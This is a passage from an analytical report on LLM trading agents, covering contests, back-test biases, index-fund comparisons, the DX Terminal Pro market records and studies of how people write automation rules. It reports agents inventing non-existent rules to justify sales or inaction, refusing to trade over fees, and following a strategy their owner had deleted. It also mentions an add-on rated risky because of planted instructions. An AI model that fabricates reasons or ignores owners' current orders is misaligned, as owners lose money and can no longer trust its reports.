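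Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, said language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated system around them even to have a chance. He said this although he had good reason to praise the models, since Nof1 plans to sell a system that lets retail traders build their own agents. Nof1 also found that trivial changes to the prompt could alter how a model traded, which is a problem for owners who configure an agent in words.

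### Newer trials

Alpha Arena's next season had still not begun in late November 2026, according to Sina, but other organisations have run trials with newer models. In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong's business school gave ten models $100,000 each to trade currencies, precious metals and a US share index. After six weeks, the results ranged from a gain of about 10% to a loss of 15.1%, according to the school's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). The announcement describes live prices but doesn't make clear whether the money was real. It also names Qwen as the most profitable model in one passage and Kimi in another.

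DeepSeek finished second in Alpha Arena's first round but last in Hong Kong. In the Hong Kong contest, DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, while the leaders made between 500 and 800. Grok finished fourth in Alpha Arena's first round and had the best result in its second. The model versions and markets differed each time, so a model may have been better suited to one of the markets. But luck would also change the rankings between contests, so a model's last result is not a reliable basis for choosing it.

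ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 AI trading contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a winner from almost any contest, even if most entrants lost money.

Agents have not done better with more complicated products. *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark for trading options, found negative typical returns in every task. An option is the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, and its value can fall to nothing within a day. Agents that could not see their existing positions had falls from peak to trough that were roughly three times as large on average. Missing account data, which cost Lobstar Wilde so much in a transfer, can therefore hurt an agent's trading too.

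Paying for a more expensive model may not help much either. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) replayed 416 situations that their trading agents had faced, using three leading models. On average, each model's choices fell short of the best achievable result by between 2.63% and 2.64%, too close to rank the models. Running all 416 situations cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5, or about 2 cents and 49 cents a decision. At one decision per trading day, the more expensive model would cost about $123 a year, nearly 10% of an account holding $1,250, the average at Robinhood. The situations came from only seven days, so a difference could still appear over a longer period, but it would have to be large to cover that cost.

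### How long it takes to show skill

The usual measure of a strategy's quality is the Sharpe ratio, *S*. It is the average yearly return above the return on cash, divided by the volatility, or how widely the yearly return varies around its average. A strategy that beats cash by an average of 15% a year, with a volatility of 15%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most professionals would consider good.

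A good average could still be luck, and more years of data make luck a less likely explanation. Over *T* years, the uncertainty in the average return is about the volatility divided by √*T*. Dividing the average return by that uncertainty gives the t-statistic:

t ≈ S√T

Researchers commonly require a t-statistic of at least 2, because a strategy with no real return would produce one that far from zero only about one time in twenty. A strategy with *S* = 1 needs about four years to reach 2 on average, and even then it has only an even chance of passing, because its measured result is as likely to be below its true average as above it.

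Alpha Arena's first round lasted seventeen days, or about 0.047 of a year, and the square root of that is about 0.22. A good strategy would therefore have an expected t-statistic of only 0.2 in that round, and it would need a Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach 2. Over the six weeks in Hong Kong, a good strategy's expected t-statistic rises to about 0.34. The formula assumes that one day's return does little to predict the next and that volatility stays fairly steady, which is generous for crypto.

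Nof1 says it allows leverage partly to get faster feedback. Leverage makes the account balance move faster, but it multiplies the average return and the volatility by the same factor, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same and the t-statistic grows no faster. Borrowing costs make both slightly worse. Adding more models to the contest doesn't solve the problem of telling skill from luck either, because they all trade over the same days, and one market swing can make most of them look good or bad at the same time.

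Repeating a live trading contest would make its results more reliable, but the market cannot be replayed. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out this problem and adds that models may trade very differently from run to run, even on settings meant to remove randomness. The result of a single run therefore depends partly on chance, both in the market and in the model's output.

Short contests are better evidence of how agents behave than of how much they will earn or lose in future. Qwen placed 1,418 orders, and the fees on that many trades can drain an account even in a flat market. A loss of 63% in 17 days shows that the agent took large risks, which most savers would want to know, but it does not show that the same model would lose money in the next 17 days.

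### Why back-tests flatter a model

A back-test can cover years of trading in an afternoon, but it can also make a bad agent look good. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) explains several ways this can happen.

One is that an agent tested on past prices may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over various 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 53% of the time. Its guesses were much less accurate for periods after its training data ended. An agent does not always benefit from this knowledge. In Wang's own back-tests, showing the models real company names and dates mainly led them to hold more shares and did not clearly improve which shares they chose.

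A back-test can also give an agent news before it was published. Suppose a company announces excellent profits at five past four, after the US market has closed. A back-test that matches news to prices by date will treat the announcement as known at the four o'clock close, and let the agent buy before the price jumps. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and bet against the share after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% a trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.067% when each headline was released at its true time and the order was filled at the next opening.

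Selection can also make a worthless strategy look good. Such a strategy has about one chance in 44 of producing a t-statistic above 2 by luck. Someone who tries 20 unrelated worthless strategies has a 37% chance of finding at least one that passes, and with 100 the chance is about 90%. An advertisement that shows only the winner leaves out how many strategies were tried, which readers need to know to judge the result. The choice of shares can have a similar effect. Wang's test used 56 of today's largest US companies, though nobody in January 2020 knew which companies those would be. Holding all of them in equal amounts would have returned 40.1% in 2020, when an S&P 500 fund returned 17.2%.

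Trading costs can erase small gains. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of the tone of headlines slightly predicted the next day's returns. But following them meant replacing 82% of the top-rated shares every day, and a cost of 0.027% on each purchase and each sale would have used up the gain.

When a customer asks an agent to "test this idea on the last five years", the model may choose companies that its training data shows did well in those years, and the customer may keep adjusting the rule until the chart looks good. Robinhood's own example was a mean-reversion strategy, and in Wang's back-tests a textbook version of that rule gained 4.9% in 2026 and 6.3% in 2020, well behind the S&P 500 fund in both years.

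In paper trading, agents can't rely on remembered prices, because nobody knows tomorrow's prices. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest in which agents trade US shares every hour with $10,000 of imaginary money. It reports that advanced models often struggle to turn their knowledge of finance into profitable trades. But paper trading can still be easier than real trading. In the paper accounts that Barton and colleagues studied, every order went through at the current market price, and the agents never paid the regular charges that holders of perpetual futures owe one another.

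### Buying an index fund instead

A lay user could instead put the same money into a fund that holds the whole market and leave it there. The most careful comparison so far is Wang's back-test, which covers a rising market (2 January to 11 November 2026), the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Every agent started with an imaginary $100,000, made decisions every five trading days and could hold up to ten shares. Wang released each headline only after its publication time, charged trading costs, and hid names and dates in the runs shown here.

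| Strategy | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund, bought and held | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 shares in equal amounts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
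| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

Every model did worse than the fund in 2026 and better in 2022. In 2022 the agents kept on average more than half their money in cash, which doesn't fall with the market, so their better results that year don't necessarily show good judgment. An investor who had put half the money in the fund and half in cash would also have lost about half as much as the market did.

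Wang separated these effects by calculating what each agent would have earned from its exposure to the market and to broad types of share, such as growth companies, alone. The remainder, called alpha, could reflect skill. In 91 runs, including some with names visible, no agent had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a plausible range from −4.7% to just above zero. Replacing each share an agent traded with a random one from the same industry gave results about as good.

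The alpha from a single run has a typical uncertainty of 7.2 percentage points a year, so one run cannot rule out a small edge. The ranking of the six models in the table means little, because two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 points apart on average, and three of the models have only one run per period. The average over all runs is better evidence, but none of the six is among the largest commercially available models, so a stronger model might do better.

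The trend-following rule beat every agent in 2026 and 2020, but this is not a good reason to adopt it. It was one of five textbook rules Wang tested, and another, which bought shares at new 20-day highs, lost 6.5% in 2026 and 15.1% in 2022. Choosing the best of the five after seeing their results would repeat the selection mistake.

In 2026, the best model in the table would have earned about $101 on $1,250, and the fund about $151. A $10 monthly data feed would have cost more than the agent earned. Wang also found that two models earned about as much with no headlines, or with headlines about the wrong company, as with the right ones. Paying for more news is therefore probably a poor first investment, though the experiment did not cover the other kinds of data that Robinhood sells.

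### Compared with human traders

Many people who use an agent would otherwise be trading by themselves. Large studies of day traders in markets such as Taiwan and Brazil have found that most lose money after costs. Most funds actively managed by professionals do worse than the market. An agent could therefore do better than a typical day trader and still leave its owner worse off than an index fund would.

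Barton and colleagues found that agents made money less often than people. They compared agents on their own platform, most of them trading with simulated money, with people who traded on Hyperliquid with accounts of $1,000 to $100,000. Over four days in August 2026, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% of the people's. Over a week, 15% of the active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the human accounts. Both groups typically held a position for about two hours, so the agents' worse results were not simply due to longer-term plans.

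The comparison is suggestive at best. The agents bet on rising prices in about 78% of their trades and the people in about 60%, so one week of falling prices would have hurt the agents' results more. The people also came from the exchange's leaderboard, where successful traders may be more common than in the general population. But the agents' paper trades avoided some real costs, so a fair comparison might have made their results look worse. The company behind the platform would surely have preferred a better result, which makes its account more believable.

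### Emotion and discipline

Supporters argue that an agent can help its owner by avoiding human mistakes, even if its analysis doesn't beat the market. A promotional post listed on Feedbagel says that the market never closes, people have to sleep, and "emotions kick in" when prices move wildly. People do sell in a panic or abandon a sensible plan after a bad week, and an agent that keeps to the plan overnight could save them money.

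Some evidence supports the claim about discipline. Nof1 describes a trade in which Claude bought bitcoin with a target price, a stop-loss and a condition for giving up on the trade. Over almost 16 hours, Claude was prompted 443 times and kept to the plan each time, which few people would have the patience to do. An automatic order then sold the bitcoin at the target, for a profit of about $1,840 before fees. But the plan was risky. The position was worth more than six times the account, and a fall of about 1.5% in the price of bitcoin would have triggered the stop-loss and cost roughly a tenth of the money. Claude finished the contest with a loss of 30.8%.

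Wang tested discipline more systematically by adding a prompt rule that told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The share of its money in stocks was 30.3 percentage points lower on average than in otherwise identical runs without the rule, and its largest loss from a peak was 9.4 points smaller. A prompt instruction alone worked here, but the test included no attempts to talk the model out of following it.

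The claim about emotion has less support. At the market's peak on 19 February 2020, Wang's agents had 69% of their money in shares on average. At the bottom on 23 March they had 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the recovery, only 42%. An owner who expected an agent to stay calm in the crash would have got much the same trades as a nervous human would have made. The models presumably felt no fear, but each prompt contained falling prices and a measure of market risk, and selling is a common response to both.

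Agents also time their sales poorly in ordinary markets. In a sample of 6,400 positions, Barton and colleagues found that 43% were at least 3% ahead at some point within 24 hours, but almost half of those still closed at a loss. Fixed orders to sell at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position. Most of the improvement would have come from preventing a few very large losses, and none of the exit rules tested would have made the agents profitable overall.

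The argument for using an agent to keep trading disciplined is therefore strongest when the owner already has a sound rule and wants software to follow it. A fixed-rule bot can also do this, without the cost of running a model.

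## Records from 3,505 agents that users funded and configured

DX Terminal Pro was a crypto market in which only AI agents could trade. Thousands of owners staked real money on their agents and wrote the instructions themselves, whereas in most trading trials the organisers write them. The market ran for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026, on Base, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed the agents' actions from the owner's settings to the finished trade. In a follow-up in September, Barton and colleagues reported that only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit and that the median account returned less than half of what its owner had put in.

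The researchers work for DX Research Group (DXRG), which ran the market and wrote the agents' prompts. This gave them complete logs, which outsiders rarely get, but also an interest in presenting their own system well. Trades, settings and strategies are on a public blockchain, where anyone can check them, but the figures from tests before launch are internal. The September paper does list three findings that the researchers had retracted.

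### A market for agents only

Participants needed a DX Terminal NFT, a unique crypto token, according to DXRG's launch announcement (2026). The owner then put ether into a vault, a smart-contract wallet that served a single agent. Owners funded 3,505 vaults with 4,984 ether, an average of about 1.4 each, and 3,454 of the vaults were active. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B. DXRG kept the prompt template and software checks unchanged throughout the run, so differences between vaults came mainly from the owners' instructions and what each agent already held.

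The agents traded 12 memecoins, including FEET and POOPCOIN. Every swap cost 2.3% in fees, so buying a token and selling it again at the same price turned $1,000 into about $955. From the seventh day, DXRG periodically removed the token with the lowest total market value, a process it called "reaping". The system used the money left in that token's trading pool to buy the leading token, and holders of the removed token received some of the leading token as compensation. The last token left would open to public trading.

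Owners could not buy or sell anything themselves. They could add money, change their instructions, pause the agent, or close the vault in an emergency. In a press release on the second day, DXRG (2026) said both that owners could not manually access their vaults and that they could withdraw at any time. In fact, they could withdraw ether that the agent had not spent, but tokens had to be sold before that money could be withdrawn. DXRG also warned in the release that agents might act unpredictably and that owners could lose everything. These owners were crypto traders who had chosen an openly experimental market, so they are not representative of brokerage customers.

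### From a slider to a settled swap

Owners configured their agents with five sliders, each running from 1 to 5, which set how often to trade, how risky the tokens should be, how much to spend at a time, how long to hold, and how widely to spread the money. Owners could also write strategies in plain language. *DX Terminal Pro*, a skills.sh page for an add-on that manages vaults, lists a limit of eight strategies, each with up to 1,024 characters, a priority and an expiry time.

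Suppose an owner writes "sell all FEET if it falls 25% below what I paid" and gives it high priority. The owner signs a transaction that stores the sentence and the slider settings on the blockchain, where rivals can read them. About every five minutes, the software fetches the latest instruction and settings and uses them to build a prompt, which also includes the market's rules, current prices and volumes, the vault's holdings, the agent's recent decisions and the time. The sliders change the prompt's wording. At a risk setting of 4 or 5, for instance, the software adds a line telling the model that new and little-traded tokens are valid candidates.

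Under the prompt, the model must sort each high-priority strategy into one of four types: an immediate action, a triggered action, a restriction, or an instruction to hold. The sentence about FEET is a triggered action. While FEET is down only 18%, the model should skip that strategy and consider the medium-priority strategies, then the sliders, and finally any low-priority suggestions. It must end with exactly one tool call, either to buy, to sell, or to record an observation without trading. If FEET is down 26% at the next check, the model should call the sell tool.

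Ordinary software then checked whether the token belonged to the market, the vault had enough money and the price was acceptable. If the request passed, an operator account submitted the swap. The vault's contract let this operator swap tokens, but not withdraw money, change the owner's settings or transfer ownership. The operator's rights were therefore much like those of a trade-only API key.

In this design, the owner's order to sell at a 25% loss is still an instruction in the prompt. Even if the model follows it, the price may fall much further in the five minutes between checks. The hard limits covered only trade size and price. The owner could cap each trade at between 5% and 100% of the vault's ether, and could accept a price up to a set percentage worse than expected, from 0.1% to 50%. An owner who chose the top of both ranges had almost no protection from either limit.

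The separation between owner and operator also depended on the owner keeping the private key away from other software. The skills.sh add-on needed that key, which an outside assistant could use to withdraw ether or rewrite strategies. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *dx-terminal-pro* (2026) rated the add-on high risk, partly because it brought in outside text that might contain planted instructions. Few owners probably used the add-on, since skills.sh showed three installations a week.

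According to Barton and colleagues, 99.9% of valid transactions settled. They counted only requests that had passed the software's checks, so malformed and rejected requests do not lower the figure. It also doesn't measure profit, so buying a token and later selling it at a loss would count as two successes if both transactions settled.

### Failures before launch

DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks before the market opened. To compare versions, the researchers saved 3,000 situations from test runs, each with its prices, holdings, strategies and slider settings, and gave them to the model again with a different prompt. Any change in behaviour had to come from the prompt or from randomness in the model. These controlled comparisons are the best causal evidence in the study, but they don't measure whether the agents made money. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled 4,900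 samples of the agents' written reasoning to measure how common each mistake was.

| Problem | What the agents did | Repair | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules | Justified sales with rules that did not exist | Removed law-like wording, told the model that past decisions set no precedent, and banned made-up rules | 57% of sell decisions, then 3% |
| Fee paralysis | Refused to trade because of the fee, without weighing it against the market | Put the fee next to the tokens' usual daily moves of 10% to 50% | 32.5% of decisions not to trade, then under 10% |
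| Numbers read as targets | Treated loose guidance as an exact quota | Replaced the numbers with comparisons | The highest activity setting traded less than the middle one, then more |
| Misread token rules | Sold a token whose holders were due compensation | Explained the payout before the price crash | 42.9% of the money invested, then 78.0% |
| Trading by the clock | Took the time since the last trade as a signal | Banned fixed rhythms and filtered the agent's memory | Fewer cases in the samples |

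In the plainest example, DXRG moved the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, and the share of the agents' reasoning samples that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%. The researchers report no change to the wording, the model or the market. The same version of the prompt also introduced a set of minimum rates for doing nothing, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a jump. Owners would not have known about the move, because the sentence was in DXRG's template and not in their own instructions.

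Paragraph order in the prompt could also keep an agent from following its owner's most important instruction. A high-priority strategy was supposed to override the general guidance on how often to trade. In one version, the prompt explained this exception only after the guidance, and the agent still cited the guidance in 68.6% of its decisions not to trade. DXRG fixed the problem by putting the exception first.

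Fixing fee paralysis may not have helped the owners. Most vaults went on to lose money, so hesitating over fees may have been the better choice. DXRG wanted agents to be aware of the fee without fixating on it, and people who fund a trading agent presumably want it to trade. But the researchers judged their revisions largely by measures of activity, such as the trade rate and the share of the money invested, and a prompt can improve these without making agents more profitable.

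DXRG told agents how often, at a minimum, they should do nothing, with a different minimum for each activity setting, and the model treated the minimum as a target. Agents at level 5 then traded at 8.3% of their checks, compared with 12.9% at level 4 and 10.7% at level 3, so owners who chose the highest setting got less trading than those who chose either of the two below it. The model also treated "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold equal shares, and some agents rebalanced towards equal shares at every check. DXRG could delete numbers from its own template, but any owner who writes "up to 33%" in a strategy may still get the same result.

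The agents' misreading of the token rules became apparent when the price of DOGPANTS crashed during its removal from a test market and they placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Keeping the token could have been better than selling, because holders were due compensation. But the prompt had emphasized the crash, and the agents took it as proof that the investment had failed. DXRG then added the rules to the prompt almost word for word from its documentation, with the payout first, and left the decision to the agents. This market is unusual in having a rule that contradicts the visible price, but shares have similar cases, such as a fall in price on the day buyers stop being entitled to the next dividend.

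The fix for invented rules looks less complete in the live record than in testing. Before the fix, agents had justified sales by citing rules such as "Hierarchy rule #2", which were not in the prompt. Barton and colleagues' September paper reports that fabrication affected 13.3% of live trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later, although the prompt had not changed. Among decisions to do nothing, the rate stayed between 41% and 54% throughout. These percentages are not directly comparable with the test result, which covered only sales. Still, an agent that invents a reason for doing nothing pays no fee but may fail to carry out a sale its owner ordered.

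The agents' written reasons are also an imperfect guide to why they acted. In a separate benchmark, MEMEbench, researchers reconstructed trading situations and swapped the token names, using 383 names in 18,560 calls to language models. The models chose tokens with animal names more often, even when they explained their choices with market data. So the rise from 3% to 74% shows how much more the agents wrote about fees, but the influence of fees on their decisions may have changed by a different amount.

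### Where the money went

The median vault returned 0.492 times its deposit, but owners together withdrew 4,589 ether after depositing 4,984, or 92%. Both figures can be right if losses fell mainly on smaller vaults or if a minority of owners made large gains. In a closed market like this one, money that one agent loses on a token mostly goes to another agent that sold at a better time. The total also includes some ether that owners withdrew without their agents ever having spent it, which was not a return from trading.

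Fees probably explain only part of the typical loss. The agents traded about $20 million in total, so at 2.3% the fees came to roughly $460,000. According to DXRG, the first 1,500 or so owners had already deposited $6.1 million by the second day, so fees were less than 8% of all deposits. Some vaults traded far more than others and will have paid a much larger share of their deposits in fees, but most of the median loss must have come from the prices at which agents bought and sold.

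Owners may have had another reason to want their agents to trade. MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026), a reposted article, describes a later handout of tokens to participants, weighted 80% by trading volume. If owners expected this, some may have accepted trading losses in the hope of a larger handout. The article may be unreliable, because its figures of 16 tokens and over 36,000 agents do not match the live run.

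According to the April paper, owners who specified exit conditions or changes to the settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. "Sell if it falls 20%" would belong to the first group, and "find me the next big one" to the second. In September the researchers instead compared owners who wrote concrete, numeric instructions with "the median", so it is not quite clear who the comparison group was. The ratio also doesn't show how often either group made a profit, since 4.2 times could mean 42% against 10%, or 21% against 5%.

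The most successful active group consisted of 87 owners who used the sliders and the strategy form but never the chat. Of these, 41% (about 36 people) closed in profit, meaning that after fees the vault ended up worth more than the money deployed. In a group this small, chance could easily move that figure by ten percentage points in either direction, which is not enough to explain the gap between 41% and the overall 16.2%. However, the researchers picked out this group because it had the best result, and the best of many groups usually looks better than it would in a second run.

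Nobody assigned owners to these groups at random, so the results are correlational. People who know how to write an exit rule may also know more about trading or watch their vaults more closely. Losses could also lead to more chat, because an owner whose vault is losing money has more reason to ask the agent questions. Barton and colleagues warn against concluding that chat is useless or that sliders guarantee returns. Vaults with mainly Chinese strategies were profitable more often than those with mainly English ones, but their owners also differed in how active they were and how specific their strategies were, so the difference may not be due to Qwen's command of Chinese.

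A platform could fairly easily run a randomised trial. It could require half its new customers to enter an exit rule before the agent starts, let the other half write whatever they like, and compare the two groups' returns after fees. The researchers suggest a related check in the interface, which would warn owners about contradictory instructions before the agent trades, such as writing "hold forever" but setting the slider for short holding periods.

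### Sliders and sentences

The evidence that sliders controlled behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they improved returns. The share of checks that led to a trade rose from 2.8% at the lowest activity setting to 16.8% at the highest. With a check every five minutes, that means about 48 trades a day instead of about 8. The trade-size slider had an even clearer effect, raising the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%. The settings for holding period and diversification also changed behaviour in the intended direction, but more weakly, because other rules in the prompt affected the same decisions.

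A slider's meaning is fixed in advance, so DXRG could test each of the five positions on thousands of saved situations. Nobody can do that for every sentence an owner might write. But a slider's label can also be misleading. A customer who moves "trade size" from 1 to 5 may expect somewhat larger trades and instead stake nearly everything on each one.

When the sliders and the written strategies conflicted, agents mostly followed the sliders. At the lowest activity setting, agents whose owners wrote insistently about trading still traded at only 3.95% of their checks, compared with 1.51% for the others. DXRG's next system, the crypto futures platform, had the same five sliders, but written demands for action routinely overrode the one for trading frequency. An owner who moved from one system to the other would have seen the same controls, with no reason to suspect that they now had less effect.

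Owners on the newer platform can also choose a lot of risk without noticing. The platform forcibly liquidates a leveraged position, meaning it closes the position, when the money behind it is running out. Of 205 such liquidations, 128 happened to agents that combined a strategy of chasing rising prices with the highest frequency setting, though these agents held only about 11% of the positions. Agents with the same kind of strategy and a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. This too is a correlation, though a very strong one, and the exact odds are uncertain because the number of liquidations is small.

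Prompting agents to be careful had little effect on that platform. The prompts required agents to calculate how far the price could move before a liquidation. Agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but this did not change the size of the positions they chose. Liquidations were more common when agents stated the distance (5.8% of cases, against 1.2% when they did not), perhaps because agents tended to state it when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

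An agent could keep following a written instruction after its owner deleted it. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had removed, and still cited the strategy three weeks later, presumably because its memory had kept a copy. DX Terminal Pro reduced this risk by reading the current strategies from the blockchain before each decision and telling the model to ignore strategy text from anywhere else. For an owner who cannot inspect the agent's memory, a control that replaces the old value is safer than a written instruction, because a copy of the instruction may survive deletion.

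### Agents buying together

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults (45%) bought FEET within one hour, with 441 purchases in the peak minute. The agents could not message one another, but they all used the same model and saw the same prices. Each purchase raised the volume and price that the next agent saw, so an agent looking for momentum would find it in the purchases of other agents doing the same.

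Selling could be just as concentrated. In the largest POOPCOIN sell-off, agents made 438 sales with a median gap of 9.5 seconds. The researchers counted 3,878 sell cascades during the tournament, but ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes was enough to count as one, which is a low bar. About 300,000 actions over 21 days is roughly 100 every ten minutes. If half of those were sales, spread evenly over 12 tokens, each token would see about four sales in ten minutes, and more once DXRG began removing tokens. Many of the cascades may therefore have been ordinary busy periods. The FEET episode is much stronger evidence of herding, because almost half the vaults were very unlikely to converge on one token in the same hour by chance.

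Two further figures are easy to over-interpret. Portfolios became more alike, with the average overlap between two vaults rising from 0.304 to 0.473, where 1 means identical holdings. Some of that rise was bound to happen because the number of tokens fell and holders of removed tokens received the leading one. Barton and colleagues also stress that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the token. They take this as a sign that different mandates can produce different behaviour from one model, but a single sale among hundreds of purchases is enough for a period to count.

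Researchers cannot use the live record to separate the effects of the shared model, the shared prompt and the ordinary appeal of a rising memecoin, which also draws in human traders. A result from DXRG's futures platform suggests that what the prompt displays strongly affects which coins agents choose. The prompt there listed the three coins with the largest gains, and agents chose the third-ranked coin about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was in a similar market state but not listed. This comparison is close to an experiment. A platform can therefore steer many agents towards the same asset through the layout of its prompt, which the owners did not choose.

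Other research on herding is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information, and another study in which models copied the analyst ratings they were shown. DXRG's agents were closer to the second case, because other agents' trades dominated the information in their prompts. The survey found no study that had applied standard herding measures to live agent trading. Those measures compare the number of traders on one side of the market with the number expected by chance, and the count of cascades doesn't include that comparison.

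Similar behaviour is not always harmful. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices moved closer to an asset's true value as language-model agents replaced traders who acted at random, because the agents shared accurate information. But *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review, cites a simulation in which agents that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and in which more capable models acted more alike. The first result probably does not apply to FEET, because a memecoin has no earnings on which to base its price.

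Herding mostly hurts owners by giving them worse prices. An agent that joins a rush late buys from those that bought early, and when it tries to sell, hundreds of others may be selling too. A clever strategy helps little if many other owners have written similar ones and the same model interprets them all. Variety between platforms could reduce the problem, but only if they use different models and show them different data.

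### Walbi's beta figures

Walbi (2026), a crypto trading platform, also ran a trial in which users configured their own agents, but it published much less detail. It announced in March that more than 1,000 people took part in the 14-week closed beta, from October 2025 to January 2026. They created over 9,500 agents by describing strategies in plain language, and the agents made 187,000 trades in live crypto futures markets. That is about nine agents per person and 20 trades per agent.

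Walbi says that a majority of the agents finished "in positive territory", with uneven results that depended on how volatile the market was. A majority is far more than the 16.2% in DX Terminal Pro, but Walbi does not give the exact percentage, the average return or the size of the losses. It also counts agents, although counting users would be more useful. If one user runs nine agents, and five gain $1 each while four lose $50 each, a majority of the agents have made money but the user has lost $195. Most users tried several configurations before settling on one, so it also matters whether the count includes the agents they abandoned.

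Noda (2026), in *9,500 AI Agents, 187,000 Trades, Zero Lines of Code*, asks how many of the agents were profitable after fees. Noda also notes that Walbi offers leverage of up to 500 times, so a 0.2% price move in the wrong direction can wipe out the stake. Results with such leverage can look good for weeks and then collapse in minutes. These doubts do not come from a hostile source, since the article praises the beta as meaningful data and appeared on the blog of a company that sells blockchain infrastructure.

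HackerNoon published the announcement as a press release and checked only its grammar. The announcement supports the modest conclusion that people without programming skills can set up thousands of trading agents and that these agents will trade. Walbi also runs a marketplace where customers can put money behind other people's agents based on their track records. Among the 9,500 agents available, some would have excellent records by luck alone. Walbi could make its claim much more informative by publishing the share of users who profited after fees, counting their abandoned agents.

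## User studies and surveys: what people understand and supervise

DX Terminal Pro and Walbi recorded what thousands of owners told their agents, but not what the owners expected to happen. No published study seems to have had non-programmers set up an agent with real money and then tested whether they understood it. The best available evidence on whether they can write a mandate, set an agent's permissions and supervise it comes from research on other software, much of it for home automation or coding.

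### Misreading one's own rules

Millions of people have automated their homes and online accounts with "if this, then that" rules, a practice researchers call trigger-action programming. The rules are about as long as a simple mandate and read like ordinary English, so people's mistakes with them are a reasonable guide to those that owners of trading agents might make.

People often confuse events, which happen at one moment (a doorbell rings), with states, which last for a time (it is raining). Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, ran two online experiments on the difference. In the first, 60 people read ready-made rules and said when each would take effect. When the trigger was "if it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", 46 expected the action at any time during that hour. When it was "if it is raining", only 6 expected the action at any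 time during the rain, and nearly all the others expected it within ten minutes of the start. Both triggers are states, so people were guessing from the example rather than applying a general rule.

In the second experiment, 42 people, just over half of them with no programming experience, built rules themselves. One task was to send themselves an email on days when they got to work by 9:00, when work started. Half the participants wrote "if I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which requires both events to happen at the same moment, so someone who arrives at 8:50 gets no email. Only 12 of the 42 wrote a rule that works. Another task was to keep the heating off unless it was below 40°F outside. Thirty-three participants wrote the rule that turns the heating on, but only 6 also wrote the one that turns it off again.

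The same mistakes could be expensive in a trading instruction such as "if the price falls below $36, sell my 100 shares". Suppose the price is already $35 when the owner switches the agent on. An agent that waits for the event, a fall from above $36 to below it, does nothing. If the price then falls to $28, the owner loses another $700 while believing that the shares are protected. An agent that checks the state, whether the price is below $36, sells at once for $3,500, but the owner may then expect it to buy the shares back when the price recovers. If the owner never wrote a rule for buying back and the price climbs to $45, the owner misses a gain of $1,000. In the second experiment, 15 of the 42 participants made a similar assumption about a thermostat, expecting a rule that turned it up for snow to turn it off when the snow stopped.

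People also have trouble recognising faulty rules. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) describes ten kinds of fault and a test in which 153 people predicted what various rules would do. Half the rules contained a fault, and most kinds of fault made the predictions less accurate.

Repairing a rule is harder still. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) observed 30 people working for a total of 84 hours on rules that were almost right, in a simulated smart home. One set of rules kept a room bright but sometimes opened the shades while people were asleep. Participants often failed to fix such problems without help, but did significantly better with tools that suggested corrected rules and showed what each would have done in the past. These participants knew that something was wrong and could watch it happen, whereas the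 first sign of a fault in a trading agent may be a loss, which the owner may blame on the market.

A language model can ask what its owner means, which a home-automation app normally can't do, and it may often guess correctly without asking. It can also explain its plan in plain words, but the explanation only protects owners who can spot what is wrong with it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals read plain-language explanations of an AI's analysis of marketing data. The researchers told them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to find some. They still frequently missed critical flaws, including many that took no technical knowledge to recognise. An owner who reads an agent's account of its own back-test has much the same task, but usually isn't warned about mistakes.

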